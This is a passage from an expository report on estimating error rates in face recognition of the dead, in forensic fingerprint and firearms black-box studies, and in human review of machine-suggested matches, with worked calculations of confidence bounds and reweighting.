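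Two of the programs rejected many images as too poor, which ruled out more than a quarter of the comparisons in some groups. They still did worse on the rest than the best program, which rejected very few. The best program's developers had trained part of it on images of dead people's eyes.

Heinrich, Hubig and colleagues (2025), in *Automated identification of unknown decedents*, matched CT scans of the maxillary sinuses, the hollow spaces behind the cheeks. They compared scans of ten dead people with hospital scans of 738 patients, including those ten. The right person ranked first in five cases and in the top seven in all ten. The average score for two scans of the same person was 1.76%, against 6.96% in an earlier study in which all the scans were of living patients. The score for scans of different people barely changed, from 0.64% to 0.67%. Heinrich and colleagues attributed most of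 the drop to injuries and to the position and size of the head in the scan, and very little to changes in the bone.

They did not test a threshold, but their table of scores shows that one strict enough to exclude every false match in this small test would have missed nine of the ten right people. The highest score for a wrong person was 2.60%, and only one of the right people scored above that.

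### Blur, distance, sunglasses and light

Tests on living people can vary one image flaw at a time. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately* (2026), Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues used mugshots of 12,926 Black men. They blurred some probes and shrank others to 18 × 18 or 14 × 14 pixels before enlarging them again. In the worst images, the eyes are about five pixels apart. They searched each probe twice, once with the same man in the gallery and once without him. The table gives the share of searches that reported a match, first with the man in the gallery and then without him.

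| Probe images | Threshold set once, on clean images | Threshold reset for each quality | Ten matchers must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.8% / 0.2% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 100% / 6.1% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% / 0% | 89.5% / 10.8% | 84.2% / 3.3% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% / 0% | 64.4% / 34.9% | 33.0% / 1.6% |

An operator who keeps the clean-image threshold gets no false matches on the worst images, but hardly any matches at all. If the operator lowers the threshold until matches return, the software reports a match for about a third of the people who are not in the database. The false positive rate on poor images therefore depends heavily on whether the operator lowers the threshold. Some writers who say that blur raises false positives mean searches without a threshold. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people match low-resolution faces, counts any wrong candidate that an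 examiner picks as a false positive.

The last column shows the method that Pangelinan and colleagues propose. Ten copies of one algorithm, trained from different starting points, search the gallery, and the system reports a match only if all ten rank the same person first. When it reported a match on the worst images, it named the right man at least 97% of the time, but that figure covers only men who were in the gallery. If the rates in the bottom row held in the invented morgue, where 100 bodies have an entry and 1,200 do not, the system would return 33 true hits and 19 false ones, so 37% of its hits would be wrong.

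Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, kept the developers' recommended threshold and searched computer-generated faces against a gallery of 167. They also found that false positives were most common near the original image quality and became rarer as blur increased or resolution fell, while misses rose. Low contrast and excessive brightness, however, could produce many false positives. The miss rates are probably too low, because each edited image and its match in the gallery came from the same generated picture, whereas real pairs are taken on different days. The generator may also have produced a narrow range of faces, which would make strangers look more alike than real strangers do.

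Lighting that is too dark, too bright or uneven can raise both the FMR and the FNMR, according to *Peepers & Pixels*. Air turbulence also distorts faces seen from far away. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, simulated this turbulence only up to a moderate level. Beyond that, recognition software starts to treat the distortions as features of the face.

Sunglasses hide part of the face, which makes identification less accurate. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) reports that adding artificial sunglasses to every picture in the gallery recovered about 38% of the lost accuracy. Covering the same part of every face might also make strangers look more alike, so a team that tried this would have to measure its FMR again.

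### Carrying a test result over to the field

None of these tests has the mix of images that a particular morgue or police force will see. But if the testers have measured the FMR separately for each kind of image, the user can recalculate the average for a different mix. The testers sort their images into quality classes and measure the FMR in each class, at the threshold the field will use. Field staff then sort their own images in the same way and weight each class's FMR by its share:

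field FMR = w₁ × FMR₁ + w₂ × FMR₂ + w₃ × FMR₃

Here *w* is the share of field images in each class. Suppose that the FMR is 1 per million for good images, 10 for fair ones and 100 for poor ones:

| Class | FMR per million | Share of test | Share of field | Adds to test average | Adds to field average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fair | 10 | 15% | 40% | 1.5 | 4 |
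| Poor | 100 | 5% | 40% | 5 | 40 |
| All | | | | 7.3 | 44.2 |

The same software at the same threshold has an FMR of 7.3 per million in the test and about 44 per million in the field. If 1,200 bodies with no entry were searched against a gallery of 500 people, the test mix would produce about four false hits and the field mix about 26, some 23 of them from poor images. The rate for an image's quality class is therefore more useful to a family than the average, because a match on a good image is much safer than the average suggests and a match on a poor one is more than twice as risky.

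This method is attractive because field staff only have to grade pictures and do not need to know who anyone is. The class rates do require known answers, but a laboratory can measure them. A false-match rate requires only pairs that certainly show different people, so the laboratory can use photographs of identified bodies from elsewhere even if it has no pictures of those people alive.

The hit rate also has to be weighted by the mix of image quality in the field. If the software finds 90% of listed people from good images, 70% from fair ones and 30% from poor ones, it finds 84% of them with the test mix and 58% with the field mix. If 100 of the bodies belong to listed people, the share of hits that are false rises from 5% with the test mix to 31% with the field mix, because there are more false hits and fewer true ones.

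In practice, both the probe and the gallery photograph must be graded. Three classes of body photograph and two of family photograph make six kinds of pair, each with its own rate and share. The rates must all be measured at the same threshold, so they can't be taken from NIST's main tables, where NIST adjusts the threshold to hold the FMR constant. Worse images do not necessarily have a higher FMR. Grother found a higher FMR when heads turned away from the camera, but in tests by Pangelinan and colleagues the most degraded images had almost no false matches at the original threshold.

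### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting corrects for one kind of distribution shift, a change in the proportions of the classes. It assumes that poor images have the same FMR in the field as in the test. This assumption fails if the field contains a condition that the test did not. Suppose that a quarter of the poor images, or 10% of the total, show faces after a week in a river, and that their FMR is one in 1,000. Staff who classify them as "poor" will still calculate 44 per million, while the true rate is 134. The tests on the dead have such gaps, since Wilkinson and colleagues had no bodies in advanced decay and Bhuyian and colleagues almost never compared a dead eye with a living one. Staff can at least count the images unlike any in the test and report their share beside the estimated rate.

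A quality score may also miss whatever is causing the errors. Heinrich and colleagues found that the edge of the scanned area, which has nothing to do with anatomy, could create many matching points between different people, and even a sharp scan can have that edge.

Resemblance between people is the most serious example. Even on clean portraits, NIST found about 15 times as many false matches among young Ghanaian men as among young Polish men. If the dead and the missing in the worked example are mostly men from one valley, and each class's FMR is ten times as high for them as for the people in the test, the field rate is 442 per million, but the calculation still gives 44. Splitting the classes by demographic group would help, but it would leave fewer test images in each class.

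Finding no errors in a class with few images is only weak evidence that its error rate is low. Suppose testers compare a million independent non-mated pairs, split 80/15/5 as before, and find no false matches. By the 3/*n* rule, the FMR for the test mix is at most 3 per million. But only 50,000 of the pairs were poor, so the FMR for poor images could be as high as 60 per million. Poor images make up 40% of the field's images, so the upper bound for the field is 24 per million, eight times the bound for the test.

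The remedy is to test on the same mix of images as in the field. If the testers had split the same million pairs 20/40/40, a result with no errors would have given a bound of 3 per million for the field too, but they would have needed 400,000 poor pairs instead of 50,000. For the dead, that means finding many more photographs of damaged faces with reliable names. These are scarce. Michalski and colleagues drew on more than 500,000 mortuary images and ended up with 12 usable portraits of burned people.

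## Black-box studies of forensic examiners

Forensic examiners worked without known answers long before anyone used software to identify bodies in a morgue. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's prints and decides whether the same finger made both. The police ask for the comparison because nobody knows for certain who left the mark. If the examiner wrongly reports a match and a court convicts the suspect, the error appears in the case file as a correct identification.

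A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau made one error in every 11 million cases, because it had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), describes this reasoning as an obvious fallacy. The witness had assumed that every error was discovered.

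In 2004, an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. The FBI arrested Mayfield, who had no connection with the attack. Spanish authorities had the same print and could not confirm the match, but few cases get this kind of check. DNA has provided a similar check on some other methods. When the FBI ran DNA tests on hairs that its scientists had matched under the microscope, 11% of the matches were between hairs from different people.

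### What counts as a valid test

PCAST distinguishes two kinds of validity. *Foundational validity* applies to a forensic method in general, and requires studies showing that the same examiner reaches the same result on the same items, that different examiners agree, and that they are right often enough for the intended use. *Validity as applied* concerns a single case, and requires that the examiner has demonstrated skill with the method and used it properly. The evidence must also resemble the items in the studies, so a study of clear fingerprints does little to support a match on a smudged one.

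How to establish foundational validity depends on who decides. If fixed rules produce the answer, as in simple DNA comparisons, testers can measure each step. If an examiner decides by eye, they cannot, so PCAST accepts only a *black-box study*, which gives examiners items whose answers the testers know and counts the errors, without looking at how the examiners reached their decisions. The council set six criteria for such studies:

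- Many examiners take part, and the items resemble real evidence in quality and in the population they come from.
- Neither the examiners nor anyone in contact with them knows the answers.
- The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance.
- People with no stake in the result run the study or oversee it.
- Other scientists can obtain the data.
- Separate groups carry out several studies and reach similar conclusions.

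PCAST also wanted experts to give jurors the upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the measured rate. In 2016, the council found only two fingerprint studies and one firearms study with a suitable design.

### Two fingerprint studies and their bounds

The FBI and Noblis, a nonprofit research organisation, published the better-known fingerprint study in 2011. According to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), 169 examiners volunteered, and each judged about 100 pairs from a pool of 744, making 17,121 decisions in total. In 224 of the pairs, the mark and the print came from different people. To make these pairs realistic, the researchers searched each mark against a database of 58 million fingerprints and used one of the closest wrong results.

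The examiners made six false identifications in the 3,628 non-mated comparisons of usable marks on which they reached a conclusion. They called another 455 inconclusive, meaning they decided that the evidence did not allow a match or an exclusion. Without the inconclusives, the false positive rate was 0.17%, or about one in 604.

The Miami-Dade Police Department ran the other study, which Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014) reported in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*. In ACE-V, the standard procedure for fingerprint work, one examiner analyses, compares and evaluates the prints and another verifies the result. Examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive decisions on non-mated pairs, a rate of 4.2%. Another 403 decisions were inconclusive. The researchers did not search a large database for close lookalikes, so their pairs should have been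 easier to tell apart, yet the error rate was 25 times as high.

To turn these counts into upper bounds, PCAST used an exact version of the calculation that gives the 3/*n* rule. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the decisions are independent. The chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors in *n* decisions is the sum of the chances of seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *k*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this sum 5%:

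Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, for i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* decisions are wrong.

For the FBI study, *k* is 6 and *n* is 3,628, which gives 0.33%, or one in 306. At that rate, the examiners would have made about 12 false identifications on average, and six or fewer only one time in 20. For Miami-Dade, *k* is 42 and *n* is 995, which gives 5.4%, or one in 18.

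Clerical errors may explain much of the gap between the studies. Pacheco and colleagues thought that 35 of their 42 errors were clerical, but could not be certain. Without those 35, the rate falls to 0.7% and the bound to one in 73. PCAST calculated these figures but would not rely on them, because researchers should not discard errors after seeing the results. Counting clerical errors seems right for a morgue too, because copying the wrong number can give a family the wrong body.

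PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison is foundationally valid, with a false positive rate much higher than jurors probably expect. That conclusion was generous, because PCAST wrote in an appendix to the same report that a reliable method should certainly have a false positive rate below 5%, and the upper bound from the Miami-Dade study is above that.

### What a false positive rate leaves out

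A US court used the FBI study almost as soon as it appeared. Donny Love, on trial for bombing the federal courthouse in San Diego, asked the judge to exclude the fingerprint evidence. The judge refused, citing six false positives in 4,083 comparisons, or 0.1%. The National Institute of Justice mistakenly interprets this figure as one wrong answer in every 1,000 identifications. All 4,083 comparisons were of non-mated pairs, so 0.1% is equivalent to a false match rate, not the share of identifications that are wrong.

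The latest large fingerprint study shows how far apart the two can be. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, gave 156 examiners 100 pairs each, 80 of them non-mated, from a pool of 300. The prints for comparison came from searches of the FBI's current database, which is larger than the one in the 2011 study and should produce closer lookalikes. The examiners did not do noticeably worse:

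| Decision | Mated pairs | Non-mated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Mark of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

According to To and Cuellar (2026), *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* had 2,830 responses to mated pairs and 11,394 to non-mated pairs. The percentages therefore correspond to about 1,770 correct identifications and between 17 and 28 false ones. About 1% of the identifications were wrong, even though the false positive rate was 0.2%. With a hundred non-mated pairs for every mated pair, the same rates would have made about a quarter of the identifications wrong.

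One participant made most of the false identifications, so the 0.2% figure depends heavily on whether that person signed up. The range of prints was also narrow. To and Cuellar note that all the marks came from 150 fingers of 23 people. Each non-mated pair had about 75 responses on average, which provide a good deal of evidence about those pairs but much less about pairs from other people's fingers.

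### Cartridge cases

A gun leaves marks on the cartridge cases it ejects, and firearms examiners compare these marks to decide whether two cases came from the same gun. The Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Iowa, ran the only firearms study that PCAST considered well designed. Each of 218 examiners received 15 problems, made with cartridge cases from 25 new pistols of one make and calibre. In each problem, they compared one case with three test firings from a known gun. The case came from a different gun in ten of the problems, but the examiners did not know this.

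Examiners made 2,178 decisions on different-source problems: 1,421 exclusions, 735 inconclusives and 22 false matches. The false positive rate among conclusive decisions was 1.5%, with an upper bound of one in 46. In *United States v. Shipp* (2019), a federal court cited the upper bound and allowed the firearms examiner to testify that the marks were consistent with the defendant's gun, but not that they came from it. No separate group had repeated the study, so it did not meet the last criterion, and PCAST did not accept firearms comparison as foundationally valid.

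Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 errors, but the formula for the bound treats the 1,443 conclusive decisions as independent. Suppose the main uncertainty is how many error-prone examiners a study happens to recruit. Five out of 218 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true proportion of 4.8%, or about ten people in a group of this size. Ten people making four errors each, plus the two remaining errors, would produce 42 false matches and a rate of about 2.9%, above PCAST's upper bound of 2.2%. This is a rough calculation, but the same effect occurs when faces appear in many pairs in a benchmark.

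### Three ways to count an inconclusive

A third of the different-source decisions at Ames were inconclusive, so the error rate depends heavily on how they are counted. In round numbers close to the Ames results, take 1,000 different-source items that produce 10 false matches, 640 exclusions and 350 inconclusives:

| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
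| Leave them out | 10 / 650 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 360 / 1,000 | 36% |

Most studies treat inconclusive answers as correct, in that they include them in the denominator of the error rate but don't count them as errors. There is a good argument for this. The testers know whether two marks came from the same finger, but not whether a smudged mark holds enough detail for anyone to tell. If it doesn't, "inconclusive" is the best possible answer, and it doesn't implicate anyone.

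If inconclusive answers count toward the total, examiners can get an excellent score by avoiding decisions. PCAST reviewed an FBI firearms study that had 704 different-source comparisons and no false matches. Over all 704, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.4%. But 97% of the answers were inconclusive, and only 18 were exclusions. Counting only those 18, the upper bound is 15%.

PCAST therefore left inconclusives out of the error rate, reasoning that evidence against a defendant usually comes from a conclusive decision. Its example is a method that gives 990 inconclusives, 10 false matches and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. If the inconclusives were counted, an expert could report an error rate of 1%, although every conclusion was wrong.

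Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, report that Collaborative Testing Services, a company that sells tests to forensic laboratories, counted inconclusives as errors until about 1998. High error rates in firearms tests seem to have been one reason for the change. The argument for the old rule is that the two cartridge cases came from different guns, and an examiner who could not say so failed to solve the problem. But the resulting 36% is a poor guide to wrongful accusations, because in 350 of the 360 "errors" the examiner accused nobody.

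The best rule depends on the question. A laboratory that wants to know how many false matches to expect from 1,000 different-source items needs the 1% rate. For a defendant facing a firm conclusion, the 1.5% rate is more useful, and the share of hits that are false is more useful still. Inconclusives on different-source items do not affect that share.

Inconclusives would matter a great deal, however, if examiners behaved differently outside the test. Examiners who know they are being tested may call a hard item inconclusive when they would call it a match in a real case with a suspect in custody. If one in ten of the 350 inconclusives became a match in casework, there would be 45 false matches instead of 10, and the rate over all items would be 4.5%. Readers cannot detect this with any of the three rules. A study is most useful if it publishes all the counts, separately for mated and non-mated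 items, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### Answers that never came back

Some examiners who sign up for a study return only some of their answers, or none. Khan and Carriquiry found that studies either drop these examiners or calculate the error rate from the answers received. Both methods are accurate only if the missing answers would have been wrong about as often as the others. This assumption fails if examiners skip the hard items.

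Their best data came from a study of palm prints in which 328 examiners enrolled. Only 185 made a comparison decision on at least one non-mated pair, and those 185 completed 2,560 of their 4,070 assigned non-mated comparisons. So 44% of the enrolled examiners contributed no data to the false positive rate, and the rest did not complete 37% of their non-mated comparisons.

Khan and Carriquiry then looked at whether error-prone groups skipped more of the test. Examiners employed outside the United States made half of the false identifications, though they were less than a fifth of the active participants. They made up 19% of the examiners in the analysis and 29% of those who left more than half of the test blank. If there were no link, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern, but two other groups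 with higher error rates did not, so the evidence is only suggestive.

To find out how much difference missing answers could make, Khan and Carriquiry simulated a later firearms study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory. The study had 173 examiners and reported 20 false matches in 2,842 different-source bullet comparisons, or 0.7%. The number of these comparisons each examiner received was not published, so Khan and Carriquiry assumed 20. That makes 3,460 in total, with 17.9% of the answers missing.

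In the simulation, 163 examiners had error rates below 0.7% and ten had rates between 55% and 60%. Each examiner skipped some items, and the researchers varied the chance that examiners would skip an item they would have got wrong. When that chance was 87%, the simulated results looked like the published ones, with 20 false matches and a rate of 0.7%. With the missing answers included, the rate was 3.6%.

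A rate of 3.6% means about 125 errors in 3,460 items. Twenty are in the published answers, so the other 105 would have to be among the 618 missing ones. Examiners would then have been wrong on 17% of the items they skipped and 0.7% of those they answered. That is possible if people skip what they find hard, but it is a strong assumption, and the data the FBI researchers released later do not fit it well. Every false match came from an examiner who had answered everything. The examiners who left items unanswered had each answered exactly half, which looks more like failing to return a package than avoiding difficult bullets. Khan and Carriquiry acknowledge that their simulation does not represent the pattern in these data.

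A simpler calculation bounds the rate without assuming why answers are missing. The rate is 20 / 3,460, or 0.6%, if every missing answer was correct, and 638 / 3,460, or 18.4%, if every one was a false match. The true rate for these examiners on these items must lie between the two. Narrowing this wide range requires collecting more of the answers or learning something about the examiners and items with missing answers.

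The 2022 fingerprint test was better protected against selective answering. About 9% of its answers were missing, but according to To and Cuellar, the design did not let examiners skip or reorder items, so they could quit the test but could not answer only the easy pairs.

### Volunteers and easy items

Even a study with no missing answers covers only the examiners who agreed to take part. Khan and Carriquiry found that all the black-box studies they knew of relied on volunteers, usually recruited through the mailing lists of professional bodies. Some studies set further conditions. The FBI and Ames study, for example, accepted only qualified examiners who worked in accredited US public laboratories and belonged to the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners.

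Courts do not impose these conditions. Khan and Carriquiry collected the CVs of 60 firearms experts from a legal database and checked them for two of the conditions, membership of the association and employment by a public body. Only 38% met both. The 60 were not a random sample either, since the database overrepresents federal cases, but the black-box study clearly excluded many of the people whose evidence its results help to get admitted. If accredited examiners and association members do better work, the published rate is too low for other examiners.

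*Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 firearms studies. None had calculated in advance how many examiners and guns it needed, or gave evidence that its examiners, guns and ammunition were representative of casework. With minor exceptions, the studies also mishandled inconclusive and missing answers, and calculated confidence intervals without accounting for the links between decisions by the same examiner or about the same gun. Cuellar and colleagues conclude that the error rates of firearms examiners remain unknown.

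The choice of items can affect the measured error rate even more than the choice of examiners. Four of the firearms studies that PCAST reviewed used a "closed set", in which the gun that fired each questioned item was always among the candidates, so an examiner could get every answer right by picking the closest one. Together, these studies had two false matches in about 10,200 conclusive answers, or 0.02%, and almost no inconclusives. A study by Miami-Dade police included two items whose gun was missing from the candidates. On those items, the false positive rate was 2.1%, roughly 100 times as high, and 42% of the answers were inconclusive. The facial comparison test that Wilkinson and colleagues ran on 29 bodies also used a closed set.

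Test makers have little reason to make their tests harder. PCAST quotes the president of Collaborative Testing Services as saying, "Easy tests are favored by the community."

Cuellar and colleagues want researchers to first establish which guns and ammunition are used in crimes, then sample from that list. They consider almost any one of the flaws enough to make a study unsound. This is fair if the aim is to tell a jury how often firearms examiners are wrong, but flawed studies can still refute a claim that examiners are nearly perfect. When volunteers who know they are being tested make false matches on new pistols of a single model, that is good evidence that working examiners make them too.

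### The Justice Department's reply

NDAA (2016), the association of US district attorneys, complained that the criteria in PCAST's 2016 report were "unilaterally imposed" and argued that courts should decide what evidence to admit. In an addendum replying to its critics, PCAST repeated that the only way to find out how reliable a subjective method is would be to see how often examiners get the right answer.

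The US Department of Justice announced in 2016 that it would not follow the recommendations. In 2021, while judges were citing the report to limit firearms evidence, the department published a statement rejecting three of the council's claims: that comparing patterns is a form of measurement, that a study must meet all the design criteria to count as validation, and that only black-box studies can establish error rates.

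The Department of Justice bases its argument about measurement on the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), which PCAST had cited. The vocabulary defines a measurement as a process that yields a quantity, and it excludes "nominal" properties, which have a value but no size. An examiner compares two patterns and reports "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive". Because these results are words, the Department concludes that the examiner has measured nothing and that the standards of measurement science do not apply. It adds that US courts can admit expert evidence based on experience, whether or not the method is scientific.

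The legal point may be correct, and PCAST did not claim to decide what courts should admit. But the definition proves very little about error rates, because an answer that is not a number can still be wrong. The vocabulary's own examples of nominal properties include a person's sex and the sequence of amino acids in a protein. Laboratories sometimes make mistakes in determining both, and a tester with known samples can count how often.

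Cuellar and colleagues make a similar case from medicine. A radiologist also interprets an image, such as a mammogram, using training and experience, and reports a conclusion in words. Researchers routinely measure how often such conclusions are wrong, and regulators publish guidance on how to do it. Firearms examiners have compared their own work to a clinical blood test.

Experience is also a weaker foundation than the Department of Justice suggests. People learn from experience when they find out they were wrong, and examiners seldom find out in casework. An examiner whose mistakes have gone uncorrected for 30 years may feel as sure as one who has been right all that time. The same applies to morgue staff and to the developers of a system whose matches nobody checks.

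The objection to an all-or-nothing list of criteria is stronger. PCAST itself was sometimes flexible, accepting the 2011 fingerprint study as well designed while noting that the study lacked an important feature, an organiser with no stake in the result. A study that fails one criterion can still be informative if readers can tell whether the flaw is likely to raise or lower the measured error rate.

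### From examiners to software

By PCAST's definition, a face recognition system with a fixed threshold is an objective method, because it reaches a result without human judgement. The council hoped that software would take over fingerprint comparison too, partly because testers could then estimate error rates from millions of comparisons. Most of PCAST's criteria apply directly to software. Testers should have no stake in the result, use items with known answers, and decide on the analysis before they see the scores. The items should resemble images from real use in quality and in the people they show.

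The 2011 fingerprint study also offers a good way to choose non-mated pairs, which is to search a large gallery. The search picks out the strangers who look most alike, and those pairs lead to false matches in use. Pairing people at random produces few of them. Testers can run the same kind of search on a gallery after removing the right person from it, as Michalski and colleagues did with their mortuary photographs.

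Software also gives an inconclusive result when it rejects an image, although vendors rarely call it that. In the same mortuary test, the software rejected 76% of the faces. Suppose a vendor searches 1,000 images of people who are not in the gallery, the software rejects 760, and 12 of the other 240 return a match. The vendor can correctly report an FPIR of either 5% (12 / 240) or 1.2% (12 / 1,000). Staff estimating how many false names to expect from 1,000 bodies need the lower figure, while a family whose photograph the software accepted needs the higher one. If the staff switch off the quality check to get more results, neither figure accounts for false matches among the 760 images the software would have rejected. A vendor should therefore publish the number of rejections beside the number of false matches, with separate counts for people who are in the gallery and people who are not.

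The upper bound works the same way for software, but a different sample limits it. In a study of people, the result depends on which examiners took part. One version of a program at one threshold is like a single examiner who handles every case, so it doesn't need to be typical of other programs. The uncertainty comes from the number of different faces and the range of images in the test.

Repeating a comparison to check a match is far less useful with software than with human examiners. In the 2022 fingerprint test, no two examiners made the same false identification. In a follow-up to the 2011 study about seven months later, examiners saw four of the pairs they had wrongly identified, and none repeated the mistake. At Miami-Dade, second examiners checked 15 of the 42 false identifications and confirmed none. Human errors like these are partly lapses, and a colleague who doesn't know the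 first result can catch them. A program that matches two strangers will usually do so every time it compares the same two pictures, so running it again adds no evidence. A different program may also produce the false match because of the same resemblance.

PCAST warned that examiners who know they are being tested may do better than in casework, and recommended hiding test items among real cases. Software itself avoids this problem because it treats a test image like any other, but the people running it may still choose better photographs or a stricter threshold for a demonstration than they would in ordinary work.

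Those people also make errors that a test of the software alone will miss. For DNA comparison, PCAST notes that human and technical failures, such as swapped samples, may be hundreds of times more common than chance matches between two people's profiles. A morgue can attach the wrong number to a photograph or file a missing man under his brother's name. If one match in 200 goes wrong this way, lowering the software's FMR from one in a million to one in ten million will make almost no difference to families.

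A black-box study of identification in a morgue would have to cover the whole process from photograph to name, including everyone who makes a decision. If a relative chooses from a list of faces, the method is subjective by PCAST's definition, however precise the scores used to make the list. Researchers therefore have to test people as well as software, and some have done so by giving both the same face comparisons.

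## Experiments on people who review machine matches

Police forces and passport offices usually pass the software's candidates to a person, who picks one or rejects them all. A stranger then gets a wrong name only if the search returns a false candidate and the reviewer accepts it. For people who are not in the gallery,

false positive rate after review = FPIR × a

where *a* is the chance that the reviewer accepts a false candidate once the search has returned one. With an FPIR of 5% and an *a* of 20%, one search in a hundred for an absent person ends in a wrong name. A search with no threshold has an FPIR of 100%, so the rate after review is simply *a*, and the reviewer is the only safeguard.

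Ordinary face-matching tests are a poor source for *a* because researchers usually pick the strangers for them from a small collection, while a search returns the closest lookalikes among thousands or millions of people. In one such test, described in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers who compared photographs with the people presenting them accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones and did no better than students.

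### Judging the software's own mistakes

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured *a* on false matches from real software. They ran four commercial algorithms on good-quality photographs of 2,087 people, about nine million comparisons in all, and kept the highest-scoring false matches at three levels of strictness. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged nine of these false matches and three true ones without seeing the software's scores or decisions.

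The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that would pass only a loose threshold, where the false-match rate is between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. They accepted 21% of the false matches that would pass a strict threshold, where the rate is between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

Strict settings make reviewers less effective, as Edakoth and colleagues warn, but they still reduce the total number of errors. In a million non-mated comparisons, a threshold set at one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers would accept about 85. A threshold set at one in 100,000 produces ten, of which they would accept about two. The stricter threshold therefore cuts the software's errors 100-fold and the errors left after review about 40-fold.

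Although the study had 801 reviewers, the 21% figure is less reliable than it sounds because it is based on only nine pairs of faces. The study also found that reviewers accepted false matches from some algorithms nearly twice as often as from others, and Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider how well an algorithm suits human review. But there were only three pairs per algorithm at each level, so the difference could come from a few pairs that happened to look very alike.

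### Lists from a passport database

The volunteers judged one pair at a time, whereas a reviewer with a list of candidates has several chances to accept a false match. If each of eight false candidates had an 8.5% chance of being accepted, independently of the others, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.915⁸, or 51%.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports the first published test of people reviewing realistic lists of machine matches. Commercial software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs, and participants saw the eight closest faces from each search for 18 seconds. Half the lists included an older photograph of the right person. Passport staff who checked such lists in their daily work gave the right answer on 48.1% of them, and untrained students and members of the public on 47.6%.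 Seven specialist facial examiners were right on 69.1%. Individual passport officers ranged from 20% to 85%, and years in the job made no difference.

Some of the errors came from ageing, since the two photographs of an adult were almost ten years apart on average. But ageing only makes the right person harder to recognise, so it cannot explain why White and colleagues found similar error rates on the lists that did not include the right person. They concluded that the software had found strangers who were unusually easy to mistake for the applicant.

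Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave both kinds of test to super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces:

| Group | Score on face pairs | Score on candidate lists |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 97% | 76% |
| Forensic examiners | 90% | 69% |
| Students | 82% | 46% |

Only seven super-recognisers took part, and their lead over the examiners was not statistically significant. Even the best people gave a wrong answer on about a quarter of the lists.

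*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which examiners found lists of faces from newer, more accurate algorithms harder to review, whether or not the right person was on them. In a 2018 study, lengthening the list from 10 faces to 50 and 100 increased false matches and reduced correct ones.

### Scores, rankings and time pressure

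Reviewers often see other information alongside the faces. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 members of the public saw a picture of a criminal and three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most like the criminal, but they did not choose it more often. Each score received about a third of the identifications.

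The pattern was reversed for biographical details. The candidate randomly described as having committed similar crimes drew 51% of the identifications, compared with 26% for the one described as in prison at the time and 23% for the one described as a military veteran. The faces in this task were Black, those in the score task were White, and most participants were White, so the difference between the tasks may reflect race as well as the type of information. No list in either task included the criminal, so any choice was wrong, yet 74% of participants picked someone in the score task and 57% did in the biography task.

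The order of search results also affects examiners' decisions. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which researchers shuffled fingerprint search results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

Showing the software's similarity score does not seem to help people catch its errors. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 75 people judged pairs of faces with the software's verdict on the screen. They were right 29% less often when the verdict was wrong. Adding a similarity score improved their answers when the software was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong.

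Time pressure makes people rely on the software more. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants gave an answer, saw the software's verdict and could then change their answer. They changed it on 17.7% of the two-second pairs and 14.8% of the ten-second ones. Seeing the verdicts raised their overall accuracy from 65% to 79%, but this was still well below the software's 92% because they overruled many of its correct verdicts.

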